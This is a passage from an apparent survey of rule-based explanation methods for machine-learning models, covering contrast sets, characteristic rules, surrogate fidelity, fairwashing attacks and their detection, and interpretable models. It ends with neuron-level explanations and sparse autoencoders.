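Other filters keep the results short. "Homeowner and guarantor" has the same support as "guarantor" in both groups, so STUCCO drops the longer version. It also hides conjunctions whose frequency a reader could predict from their parts. In the census data, 81% of people with doctorates were men and 14% were managers. If the two were independent, 11.3% would be male managers, which is close to the actual 10.9%. In the loan data, independence would put about 18% of refused applicants in the group with both a high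 income and no past default. None of them are in it, so this conjunction is worth reporting.

Without such filters, the output can be unreadable. According to Dwyer, an ordinary association-rule miner, which lists frequent combinations of values, found 26,796 rules for people with bachelor's degrees and 1,674 for people with doctorates. At least 25,122 of the bachelor's rules therefore had no matching doctorate rule to be compared with.

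None of STUCCO's filters removes "homeowner" from the loan results, because the difference is large and statistically significant and the pattern is already as short as possible.

### Ratios and quality scores

Two neighbouring fields look for the same kind of pattern but rank the results differently. Emerging-pattern mining uses the ratio of the two supports, called the growth rate. Subgroup discovery looks for groups that are both large and unusual, and gives each one a quality score. A common score is weighted relative accuracy:

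WRAcc(X, c) = P(X) · [ P(c | X) − P(c) ].

The first factor is the rule's coverage, and the second is its precision minus the overall share of class c. For "homeowner" the score is 0.40 × (0.95 − 0.53) = 0.168.

Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009), in *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery*, showed that the three fields differ mainly in vocabulary. For two groups, weighted relative accuracy is equal to

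P(c) · (1 − P(c)) · [ support in class c − support outside it ].

The factors in front of the bracket are the same for every pattern in a data set, so this score ranks patterns in the same order as the difference in support. The growth rate ranks them in the same order as precision. For "homeowner", a precision of 95% gives odds of 19 to 1, and multiplying by 47/53 to adjust for the sizes of the two groups gives the growth rate of 16.8.

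| Pattern | Support among approved | Support among refused | Difference (points) | Growth rate | WRAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | 71.7% | 0% | 71.7 | infinite | 0.179 |
| homeowner | 71.7% | 4.3% | 67.4 | 16.8 | 0.168 |
| high income | 83.0% | 23.4% | 59.6 | 3.5 | 0.149 |
| past default | 54.7% | 23.4% | 31.3 | 2.3 | 0.078 |
| high income, no past default | 28.3% | 0% | 28.3 | infinite | 0.071 |

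Every measure ranks "homeowner" above "high income", although the model uses income and ignores home ownership. In the fourth row, past defaults are more than twice as common among approved applicants as among refused ones, and the difference passes STUCCO's test. A past default never counts in an applicant's favour in the model, but 29 of the 40 applicants with a default also have a guarantor, which is why the model approves them. A reader who took this pattern as a description of the model would get the direction of the effect wrong.

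The growth rate also ignores coverage, so a pattern that fits one approved applicant and nobody else has an infinite rate, just as "guarantor" does. *Contrast Pattern Mining* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2022) lists variants that deal with this, including one that adds a chi-square test. Scores that reward coverage can instead favor a large subgroup that doesn't differ from the population. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a subgroup alongside one about half its size that does differ. When the smaller subgroup had only 30 cases, a score weighted by size ranked the larger one higher more than 20% of the time.

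Yang and colleagues also proved that the most unusual subgroup of a given minimum size is, in general, a union of several regions, which a single conjunction cannot describe. In the loan model, for example, "a guarantor, or a high income with no past default" covers 53 applicants, all of them approved. No single conjunction that covers at least half of the applicants has the same outcome for everyone it covers.

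### Predicted labels and true outcomes

Contrast sets normally describe differences in the world, such as who earns more. They describe a model only if the analyst groups the cases by the model's predictions. Müller and colleagues state that their rules explain the predicted class, not the true one. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) go further and fit conjunctions that are consistent with all of a model's predictions on past data. That requirement would exclude the homeowner rule, which has two exceptions.

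Suppose the bank later learns which of the 100 applicants repaid a loan from some lender, and that the 55 with a high income did and the 45 with a low income did not. The model's decisions match these outcomes in 80 cases. If an analyst groups the applicants by repayment, "high income" has a support of 100% in one group and 0% in the other, a perfect contrast, but the model refused 11 of those 55 people. "Guarantor" looks much weaker, with a support of 53% among those who repaid and 20% among those who did not, although the model approves every applicant who has a guarantor.

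The mistake is easy to miss when a model is accurate, because its predicted labels nearly match the true ones and both searches return similar patterns. The labels differ only on the cases the model gets wrong, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

A different search uses the true outcomes to compare the model's correct decisions with its incorrect ones. The model's error rate here is 20% overall, but it is wrong about all 11 applicants with a past default and no guarantor, who all repaid, and all nine with a guarantor and a low income, none of whom repaid. These patterns show where the model fails, which a rule about its approvals would not. They need the same statistical tests as any other contrast set, because a search through thousands of small groups will find some with a high error rate by chance.

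### Discriminative and characteristic rules

The direction of a mined rule changes its meaning. A discriminative rule is "if these conditions hold, then this class", and its confidence is its precision, P(class | conditions). A characteristic rule is "if this class, then these conditions", and its confidence is P(conditions | class), the conditions' support in that class. Jabbar and Zaïane note that contrast-set algorithms come in both forms.

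In the loan example, the discriminative rule "if high income and no past default, then approved" has a confidence of 100%. The reverse rule, "if approved, then high income and no past default", has a confidence of only 28%, because most approved applicants relied on a guarantor. The rule "if refused, then no past default" has a confidence of 77%. It accurately describes refused applicants, but it would badly mislead an applicant who wanted to know why the bank refused her.

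One argument for characteristic rules is that they describe a class more fully than discriminative rules, which may name only the one or two features that set it apart. *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones* adds that characteristic models, which are longer, are more robust when data are missing.

*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) introduces CEGA, which explains models with characteristic rules. CEGA runs a local explainer, such as anchors, LIME or SHAP, on many predictions and turns each explanation into a list of feature values and a class. An association-rule miner then finds values that often appear with the same class. CEGA keeps the rules of the form "if class, then conditions" and removes a rule if a shorter one for the same class has higher confidence.

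Alkhatib and colleagues compared CEGA, using anchors as its local explainer, with anchors alone on 20 data sets. The models were boosted trees. Fidelity did not differ significantly on their main measure, but CEGA produced only 3 to 20 rules per data set, while anchors produced 9 to 842. On the income data, seven CEGA rules matched the model's predictions on 88% of test cases, compared with 91% for 378 anchors. CEGA did much worse in the tests by Müller and colleagues described earlier.

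They then switched the explainer to SHAP and ran CEGA in both directions. Six of the 20 results are below. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules and the model agreed.

| Data | Characteristic: fidelity | Rules | Discriminative: fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.89 | 7 | 0.77 | 177 |
| Compas | 0.88 | 53 | 0.75 | 511 |
| German credit | 0.80 | 29 | 0.78 | 110 |
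| Customer churn | 0.89 | 4 | 0.87 | 224 |
| Steel plate faults | 1.00 | 9 | 0.63 | 136 |
| Software defects | 0.79 | 6 | 0.82 | 184 |

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that the rule format has a significant effect and that characteristic rules give higher fidelity than discriminative rules. However, they tuned the confidence threshold for characteristic rules to maximise fidelity on a development set, but fixed it at 100% for discriminative rules to limit the number of rules. This difference in thresholds may explain some of the gap in fidelity.

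The fidelity scores also don't measure how reliable a single rule is when someone reads it on its own. Alkhatib and colleagues got the prediction for each case by combining all the rules with a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence for each class.

CEGA's confidence figures need even more care, because they count lists made from the explanations rather than applicants. The paper explains that a confidence of 100% means that all members of the class share the features. But in its rules for German credit, the class "bad" implies that the loan is for education with a confidence of 0.993 and that it is for a new car with a confidence of 0.987. These cannot both be shares of applicants, because each loan has one purpose. CEGA makes one list per class for each applicant, and if the lack of some value counts in favour of one class, it adds that value to the list for the other class.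 An applicant who is not buying a new car can therefore contribute "new car" to a list labelled "bad". The rule means roughly that the explainer's weights usually count a new car against the applicant, and it does not measure how often such loans occur.

### Mined rules and anchors under Venn prediction

A precision of 100% is weak evidence if the rule covers only three cases. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, took this into account by giving each rule a range instead of a single figure. They set aside some calibration cases and found the n cases that satisfied the rule. If the model assigned the rule's class to k of them, the lower and upper bounds on the rule's fidelity are

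k / (n + 1) and (k + 1) / (n + 1).

A rule that is right on 3 of 3 cases gets a range of 75% to 100%, while one that is right on 99 of 99 gets 99% to 100%. The "homeowner" rule, right on 38 of 40, gets 92.7% to 95.1%. This narrow range correctly reflects the rule's reliability for applicants like these, but it does not show whether the model uses home ownership.

The mined rules in this comparison depended on anchors. The team ran anchors on a development set, pooled all the conditions from the resulting rules, and listed which conditions held for each case along with the model's prediction. An association-rule miner then looked for new combinations of these conditions. The comparison used boosted-tree models on 12 data sets.

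The table shows half of the results. "Lower bound" is the average for the model's class over the rules that apply to a case. It includes only cases that both methods cover. The last two columns include every case and count a case with no applicable rule as zero.

| Data | Mined: lower bound | Anchors: lower bound | Mined: coverage | Mined: all cases | Anchors: all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
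| Ada | 0.926 | 0.917 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Bank marketing | 0.953 | 0.918 | 84% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Compas | 0.931 | 0.906 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mushrooms | 0.995 | 0.981 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Phishing websites | 0.971 | 0.942 | 62% | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Telecom customers | 0.920 | 0.907 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.87 |

For cases where both methods had a rule, the mined rules had a higher lower bound on 11 of the 12 data sets, by at most four percentage points, and tied on the other. When uncovered cases were included, anchors scored higher on 11 data sets and tied on one, because they covered nearly every case. Mined rules would suit an analyst who wants a set of dependable patterns, while anchors would be better for a bank that must give every applicant an explanation.

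The average width of the ranges also depends on whether the rules are weighted by coverage. On the bank marketing data, the unweighted average was 38 percentage points for the anchors and one point for the mined rules. Weighting by coverage reduced the anchors' average to 0.2 points. Many of the anchors must therefore have covered only one or two calibration cases and applied to very few people.

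### Other applications, and the evidence that is missing

Subgroup discovery can also summarise many local explanations. In *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*, Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021) did this for a neural network that assigns software incident reports to one of 30 services. For each of 2,000 incidents, they generated 250 altered versions and recorded the network's output. They then divided the incidents into subgroups with short descriptions and fitted one linear model to each subgroup. With 25 subgroups, the linear models matched the network's top-ranked service with an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for 2,000 separate models.

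Those scores come from the same incidents around which the team fitted the models, so performance on new incidents could be lower. The conjunctions also have a different role here, which is to show where a linear explanation applies. One subgroup contains the incidents whose summary includes "stock" but not "stats", and only about 41% of these belong to the stock service, so its description would be a poor rule for predicting the service.

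*Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness of Graph-based* (2025) lists other models that researchers have explained with association rules, including networks that classify time series and a random forest that predicts thyroid cancer. Published fidelity scores are hard to find for contrast sets that STUCCO mined from a model's predictions. The applications that Kralj Novak and colleagues describe use data about retail sales, insurance, tumour tissue and stroke patients rather than model output.

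Even CEGA and the rules in the Venn comparison were tested only for agreement with the model on held-out cases. Neither study changed the features in a mined rule to see whether the prediction would change.

### Changing the features and querying the model again

That check is simple if the model is still available. For each pattern, the analyst takes the approved applicants who have the feature, removes it, leaves everything else unchanged and queries the model again. The analyst then gives the feature to the refused applicants who lack it. The table shows the results for the loan model.

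| Feature | Growth rate | Approved applicants refused without it | Refused applicants approved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | infinite | 38 of 38 | 47 of 47 |
| homeowner | 16.8 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 45 |
| high income | 3.5 | 15 of 44 | 36 of 36 |
| past default | 2.3 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 36 |

Home ownership has no effect on anyone's decision, despite its strong association with approval. Adding a past default never gets a loan approved, and removing one never causes a refusal. Defaults do count against some applicants, because the model would approve all 11 refused applicants who have one if their records were clean. High income has a lower growth rate than home ownership but changes 51 decisions. The 29 approved high earners who would still be approved without a high income all have a guarantor.

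The analyst should change each condition in a conjunction separately and then all of them together. If either the high income or the clean record is removed, the model refuses all 15 tenants approved on those grounds, so both conditions belong in the rule. Changing conditions one at a time can miss a feature when others are enough to produce the same decision, such as the guarantor of an applicant who also has a high income and no past default.

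The altered applicants may be unrealistic, like any other overwritten input, and a feature that has no effect on the decisions for these 100 people might still affect someone else's. But testing home ownership takes only 83 queries, while an anchor can require thousands. If the bank has kept only its log of decisions, nobody can run the test, and "homeowner" can be described only as a pattern in who got loans.

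## Rules that match the predictions and misstate the reasons

Suppose the bank explains its loan model with a single rule that approves homeowners and refuses everyone else. This surrogate agrees with the model on 83 of the 100 applicants. A surrogate that approves only applicants with a guarantor agrees on 85, and one that approves only those with a high income agrees on 80. The homeowner rule scores almost as well as the guarantor rule and better than the income rule, even though the model does not use home ownership.

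The first two rules disagree only about homeowners without a guarantor, who make up 2% of applicants. About one in eight samples of 100 applicants would include no such person, and the two rules would then have the same fidelity.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls a surrogate's agreement with the model's predictions external fidelity and its agreement with the model's decision process internal fidelity. A general way to assess internal fidelity is to compare the surrogate's and the model's rankings of feature importance. The paper reports a lack of methods designed to assess internal fidelity for rules extracted from tree ensembles, such as random forests.

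Confusing the two kinds of fidelity can lead to a false accusation. The Compas data set is named after a proprietary scoring tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to Compas, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused Compas of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate can use race to match the scores even if Compas does not use it. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A company can also hide a feature that its model does use, by presenting a surrogate that matches the predictions without that feature.

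### Law students and a bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested whether a surrogate can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

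Using records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers then trained a model that relied on race and gender and ignored both features the students wanted. The model was itself a set of rules, so they could show it to some students directly. They also built three rule sets that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one imitation, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

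| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First imitation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second imitation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third imitation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' written reasons confirm that most of them based their decisions mainly on race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently did not help much. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% is one or two students, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

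The misleading imitations were possible because other features carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani give a condition for when this happens. Call a model or an explanation acceptable if it uses the features people want and none of those they object to. An acceptable explanation of an unacceptable model will pass a user's fidelity test if

e + 2r + a ≤ t.

Here e is the error of the best explanation of any kind, r is the share of cases on which the best acceptable model disagrees with the real one, and t is the largest error the user will tolerate. The term a is the fidelity lost by requiring the explanation of that acceptable model to be acceptable too. If e is 1%, r is 1.5% and a is 0.5%, the total is 4.5%, so a company could mislead a user who insists on 95% fidelity (t = 5%).

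### Searching for a fair-looking rule list

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for misleading rules. By fairwashing they mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions:

unfairness = | P( favourable | group 1 ) − P( favourable | group 2 ) |.

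Their program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K,

where error is the share of people on whom the list and the model disagree, and K is the number of rules. Raising β favours lists that look fair, and raising λ favours short ones. After finding the best list, the program goes on to find others, so a company has a selection to choose from. The team generated 600 lists for each of two data sets, kept those with at most half the model's unfairness, and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

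On the income data, a random forest had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women, while the chosen list had an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. Gender ranked second among the features by influence on the forest's predictions, but last by influence on the list's. On ProPublica's re-arrest data, the forest had an unfairness of 0.17 between racial groups, while the chosen list had an unfairness of 0.080 and a fidelity of 74.8%.

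The second list would convince few auditors, since it disagrees with the forest on about a quarter of the defendants. The first list is more worrying. The depth-three tree in the *ReasonX* experiments, which was not designed to look fair, had a fidelity of 92.1% on the income data, though it imitated a different model.

LaundryML can also explain a single unfavourable decision. The team applied it to 2,634 women whom the forest predicted to have low incomes and whose closest neighbours in the data showed a gender gap. For each woman, it found a rule list with no gap. Such a list is easy to find because it has to match the forest's answer only for that one woman, and a list that predicts a low income for everybody does this with zero unfairness.

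*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the experiment to four data sets, four kinds of model and four definitions of unfairness. In every combination, surrogates showed less than half the model's unfairness while exceeding the fidelity given in the last column of the table. These surrogates were logistic regressions. The paper also tested rule lists and decision trees.

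| Data | People | Groups | Model's gap in favourable predictions | Fidelity above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48,842 | women and men | 0.16–0.17 | 92% |
| Bank marketing | 41,175 | aged 30–60 and others | 0.09–0.10 | 96% |
| Compas | 6,150 | African-American and Caucasian | 0.24–0.28 | 81% |
| Credit card default | 29,986 | women and men | 0.02–0.03 | 90% |

The credit card result means little, because those models had hardly any gap to hide. On Compas, where the gap was widest, hiding half of it reduced fidelity the most.

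An auditor may not be able to expose a manipulated surrogate by testing it on new people or after the company updates its model. The surrogates' fidelity and unfairness were similar on a separate test set. One surrogate, fitted to a neural network on the income data, agreed with that network on 95% of cases and with three other models on 93% to 95%. This is not surprising, because accurate models tend to agree with each other.

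### How much unfairness a fidelity score can hide

A short calculation shows why a high score offers so little protection. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a third of the applicants are women. A surrogate can hide the whole gap by approving an extra fifth of the women. That changes its answer for 6.7% of applicants, so its fidelity can be as high as 93.3%. In general,

fidelity ≤ 1 − w · (model's gap − surrogate's gap),

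where w is the smaller group's share of the applicants. Misrepresenting the treatment of a small group costs very little. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, a surrogate can hide a gap of 20 percentage points and still have a fidelity of 99.6%.

Measuring fidelity separately for each group exposes the simplest version of this trick, because the surrogate above has a fidelity of 100% for men and 80% for women. But the company could instead use a surrogate that approves half of each group, by wrongly approving 10% of the women and wrongly refusing 10% of the men. Fidelity would then be 90% for both groups, and the surrogate would still hide the gap in approval rates.

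*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that can also catch this version, because it compares the kinds of error. For each group, it calculates T, the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F, the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. In the example, T is 100% for women and 83% for men, while F is 17% for women and zero for men. The detector measures how far the two groups' rates diverge and reports manipulation if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

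The threshold cannot be zero, because even an honest surrogate makes an unfair model look fairer. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F).

With T at 90% and F at 10%, a 20-point gap in the model shrinks to 16 points in the surrogate without anyone intending it.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also gave the detector a harder test, in which the company knows how the detector works and searches for a surrogate that will pass. One model trained on the Compas data had a gap of 0.214. The company could present a surrogate with no gap when the threshold was 0.2, but when it was 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 0.107. The researchers call the detector robust to an informed company, but even with the threshold of 0.1, the company could hide half of the unfairness.

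A stricter threshold could also lead to accusations against honest companies. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested ordinary explanation methods on four data sets and found differences in fidelity of up to 7% between groups. Bach and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared six methods and found that some, including SHAP and integrated gradients, were more likely than others to produce such disparities. A difference between groups is therefore weak evidence of intent, but it is still worth reporting because an explanation that is less accurate for women misleads them even if nobody intended it.

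### Listing every good surrogate

An auditor could ask for all the surrogates that are about as faithful as the one the company chose. Researchers call a group of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set. The loan model has three one-condition surrogates within five points of the best fidelity. One tests for a guarantor, one for home ownership and one for a high income, so fidelity alone does not support the claim that the model relies on any one of these features.

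Longer rule lists are much harder to enumerate. With 28 possible conditions, the number in LaundryML's income experiment, there are 314,496 possible lists of three one-condition rules and more than 750 million lists of five. Algorithms avoid checking every list by ruling out large groups at once. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) finds every near-optimal list up to a chosen length, and *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) addresses the same task for unordered sets of rules. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) approximates the collection of near-optimal decision trees, and proves that the output of a modified version of its algorithm includes every near-optimal rule list within a depth limit. To audit a model with these tools, an analyst would replace the true outcomes in the data with the model's predictions.

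Aïvodji and colleagues avoid listing every surrogate by searching for the least unfair one at each level of fidelity. If a plainly unfair model has a surrogate with almost no unfairness, then a company that presents a fair-looking surrogate has shown nothing about whether its model is fair. The range of unfairness was wider for the income data than for Compas, which is consistent with the table above.

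Enumeration shows how many surrogates a company could have chosen from, but not which one uses the same features as the model. A company can also use enumeration to find a misleading surrogate, which is how LaundryML works.

### Changing the features that the rules leave out

Changing a feature that the rules omit is a more direct test. As the preceding section showed, the model refuses all 38 approved applicants who had a guarantor when the guarantor is removed, although the homeowner surrogate implies that this change never affects the decision. For the bail model, an auditor could change only a defendant's recorded race and query the model again. If any prediction changes, the model uses race, however high the fidelity of a rule set that doesn't mention it.

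The conclusion is weaker if changing the entry for race changes no prediction, because the model may still infer race from other features, such as a postcode. A dishonest company can also build a model that recognises artificial inputs. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which models were biased on real data while their LIME and SHAP explanations looked unbiased. This was possible because the altered inputs these methods use often look unlike real ones, so the model can treat them differently.

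*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an attack of this kind and tested AXE, a measure of explanation quality, against it. The average AXE score was always higher for the correct explanations than for the manipulated ones. The explanations were rankings of features, so the experiment does not establish that AXE would work as well on rule sets.

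An auditor also has to know that the answers come from the model the company really uses. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a platform that gives the auditor access to a fair model but uses an unfair one for its customers. They prove that an auditor with no other source of information cannot detect the swap, however many queries it makes. They propose comparing some answers with decisions collected independently, for instance from the platform's public interface.

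The two sources need not match perfectly. In a test on the income data, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and one that altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that the auditor must not take the expected error rate from the platform, which could overstate it to hide its changes.

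### Letting the auditor choose

According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), ordinary explanation methods are ambiguous enough for a company to produce convenient explanations that nobody can contest, without any special program to find them. One response is to let the auditor choose the explanation rather than the company.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried this with the six remaining students, who explored explanations of the bail model with an interactive tool. They could ask, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The result is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well the approach works.

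The choice of data matters as well. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends to elves who earn more than ten coins a month and never to ogres. A regulator requires a decision tree fitted to the bank's decisions, with a limit on its depth to keep it readable, but lets the bank pick the sample. The tree learner starts with the question that leaves the least mixed groups, as measured by the Gini impurity. If a share e of the sample are elves, a share s have high salaries, and the two are independent, the impurity is

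2es(1 − e) after a question about salary, and
2es(1 − s) after a question about species.

The tree therefore splits on salary first whenever the sample contains more elves than high earners. In a sample of ten creatures with six elves and five high earners, the weighted Gini impurity is 0.24 after a split on salary and 0.30 after a split on whether the creature is an elf.

With more requirements, the bank can push species further down the tree. Suppose it has five other independent requirements, each of which half the creatures meet, and submits a sample that is 90% elves. The tree tests all five before it tests species. A regulator who reads only the first five levels sees a tree with 99.7% fidelity and without species in it, although the bank has refused every ogre.

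Giving the regulator control of the sample might not solve this, because species would still come sixth if 60% of the creatures in a representative sample were elves. Counting approvals for each species would expose the bank, provided that the records are genuine. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how companies could alter an audit data set so that it appears to meet a fairness standard, along with statistical tests for detecting the changes.

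An auditor who picks the surrogate has no motive to hide a feature, but cannot tell from fidelity alone which of several surrogates gives the right reasons. ProPublica chose its own linear model of Compas, and its accusation may have been mistaken because that model gave the wrong reasons.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. A model simple enough to read needs no surrogate, so a company has no opportunity to substitute a more flattering explanation. If a company made its predictions with the fairwashed income list instead of the forest, those predictions would actually be less unfair, though they might also be less accurate.

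Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate on data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules is about as accurate as Compas, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Complexity also makes clerical mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

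Rudin explains such results by the same multiplicity that makes fairwashing possible. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This argument makes a simple model plausible but does not guarantee that one exists for any particular task.

Rudin proposes that the law ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule that would require companies to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that few black boxes would pass.

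Some replies defend post-hoc explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that local explanations can complement an understanding of the whole model, and that researchers should refine and test them instead of abandoning them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out a broader criticism than Rudin's, that any match between such an explanation and the model's reasoning is coincidental. That criticism goes too far, because although correlated features make fidelity an unreliable guide to the reasons, the feature that decides most approvals in the loan example did get the highest score.

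Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also overlooks partial explanations. A rule such as "if guarantor, then approved" can be proved to hold exactly for a complicated model while leaving most of the model undescribed. Such a rule meets only part of Rudin's demand, though, because it does not show how the model computes its decision.

Companies object, as Rudin acknowledges, that they cannot easily sell a model that anyone can copy from a page. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) offers a compromise in which a company builds a model from rules, keeps the full set secret and reveals one rule to each approved applicant. In tests on three credit data sets, the revealed rules had no false positives, while LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 3% to 20%. The revealed rules are exact because they come from the model itself. If an applicant satisfies several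 rules, though, the company can choose which one to reveal.

The case for interpretable models is weakest for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and that were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. The comparisons are part of the computation, not an explanation added afterwards. But the layers that compute how similar two bird heads are remain an ordinary neural network, which nobody can read as a list of rules.

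## Rules read from a network's internal computation

Some researchers look for rules that describe when an internal part of a neural network becomes active or affects the answer. DeepRED and ECLAIRE also use the hidden layers, but their final rules contain only input features. A rule about an internal part could be mechanistically faithful if interventions on the network confirm it.

### Activations and ablation

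A neuron's activation is the number it computes for the current input. To find out whether an activation matters, a researcher can replace it with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and run the rest of the network as usual. Researchers call this ablation. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on that activation.

The two-step version of the loan program stores whether an applicant has both a high income and no past default. If we ablate this stored value by setting it to "false", the program starts refusing applicants with a high income, no past default and no guarantor, but no other decision changes. The rule "high income and no past default" describes when the stored value is true, but the rule for when ablating it changes the decision also includes "no guarantor".

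A rule that describes when a component affects the decision doesn't show what that component computes. In the scorecard version of the program, setting the income point to zero changes exactly the same decisions as ablating the stored result does in the other version. The same three-condition rule therefore fits both components, although one stores a conjunction and the other is a single point.

The choice of replacement value can also make an ablation's result misleading. Of the 100 applicants, 15 have both a high income and no past default, so the average of the stored result is 0.15, a value the program never computes. If the code treats any nonzero value as true, replacing the stored result with its average makes the program approve everyone. Ablating a neural network can likewise put the later layers in a state that no real input produces.

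### Logical descriptions of neurons

An early way to explain a neuron was to find the labelled concept that best matched its activity. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended this from single concepts to formulas with "and", "or" and "not". They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, using photographs with labels for 1,105 objects, parts, colours and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of pixels with the highest activation and searched for a formula that picked out the same pixels. They used a beam search, as the anchors algorithm does, and kept the ten best formulas in each round.

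When the formula could contain only one concept, one neuron appeared to detect bullrings. When it could contain ten, the formula listed eight kinds of sports ground joined by "or" and excluded football fields and railings. The Jaccard index between the formula's pixels and the neuron's rose from 0.05 to 0.17. The average for all neurons rose from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low. It means that, on average, only about a tenth of the pixels covered by either the formula or the neuron were covered by both.

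Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of these neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were "polysemantic", meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. They also studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One of its neurons favoured "contradiction" and tended to fire when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second. The better a formula described a neuron in this model, the less accurate the model was when that neuron fired (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene network the correlation was positive, at 0.31. A short, accurate rule for a neuron can therefore indicate that the model relies on a crude shortcut.

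These formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses labels from a model instead of from people, so that users can add their own concepts. But all three methods compare activations with labels, so a concept can score well just because it tends to occur with what actually activates the neuron, as "homeowner" did for the loan model.

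### Sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons led many researchers to look for better units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a small language model with one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few features:

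x ≈ Σ f_j(x) · d_j.

Each d_j is a direction, a fixed pattern across the activations, and f_j(x) is how strongly feature j is present in x. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing x accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. There can be far more features than neurons because only a few features are active for any one input.

Someone still has to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) object that this is subjective and often gives misleading or incomplete explanations. It is also hard to tell what switches a feature off from texts that activate it. Friedman and colleagues propose deriving rules for a feature from the network's weights instead.

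### From an attention head to pairs of features

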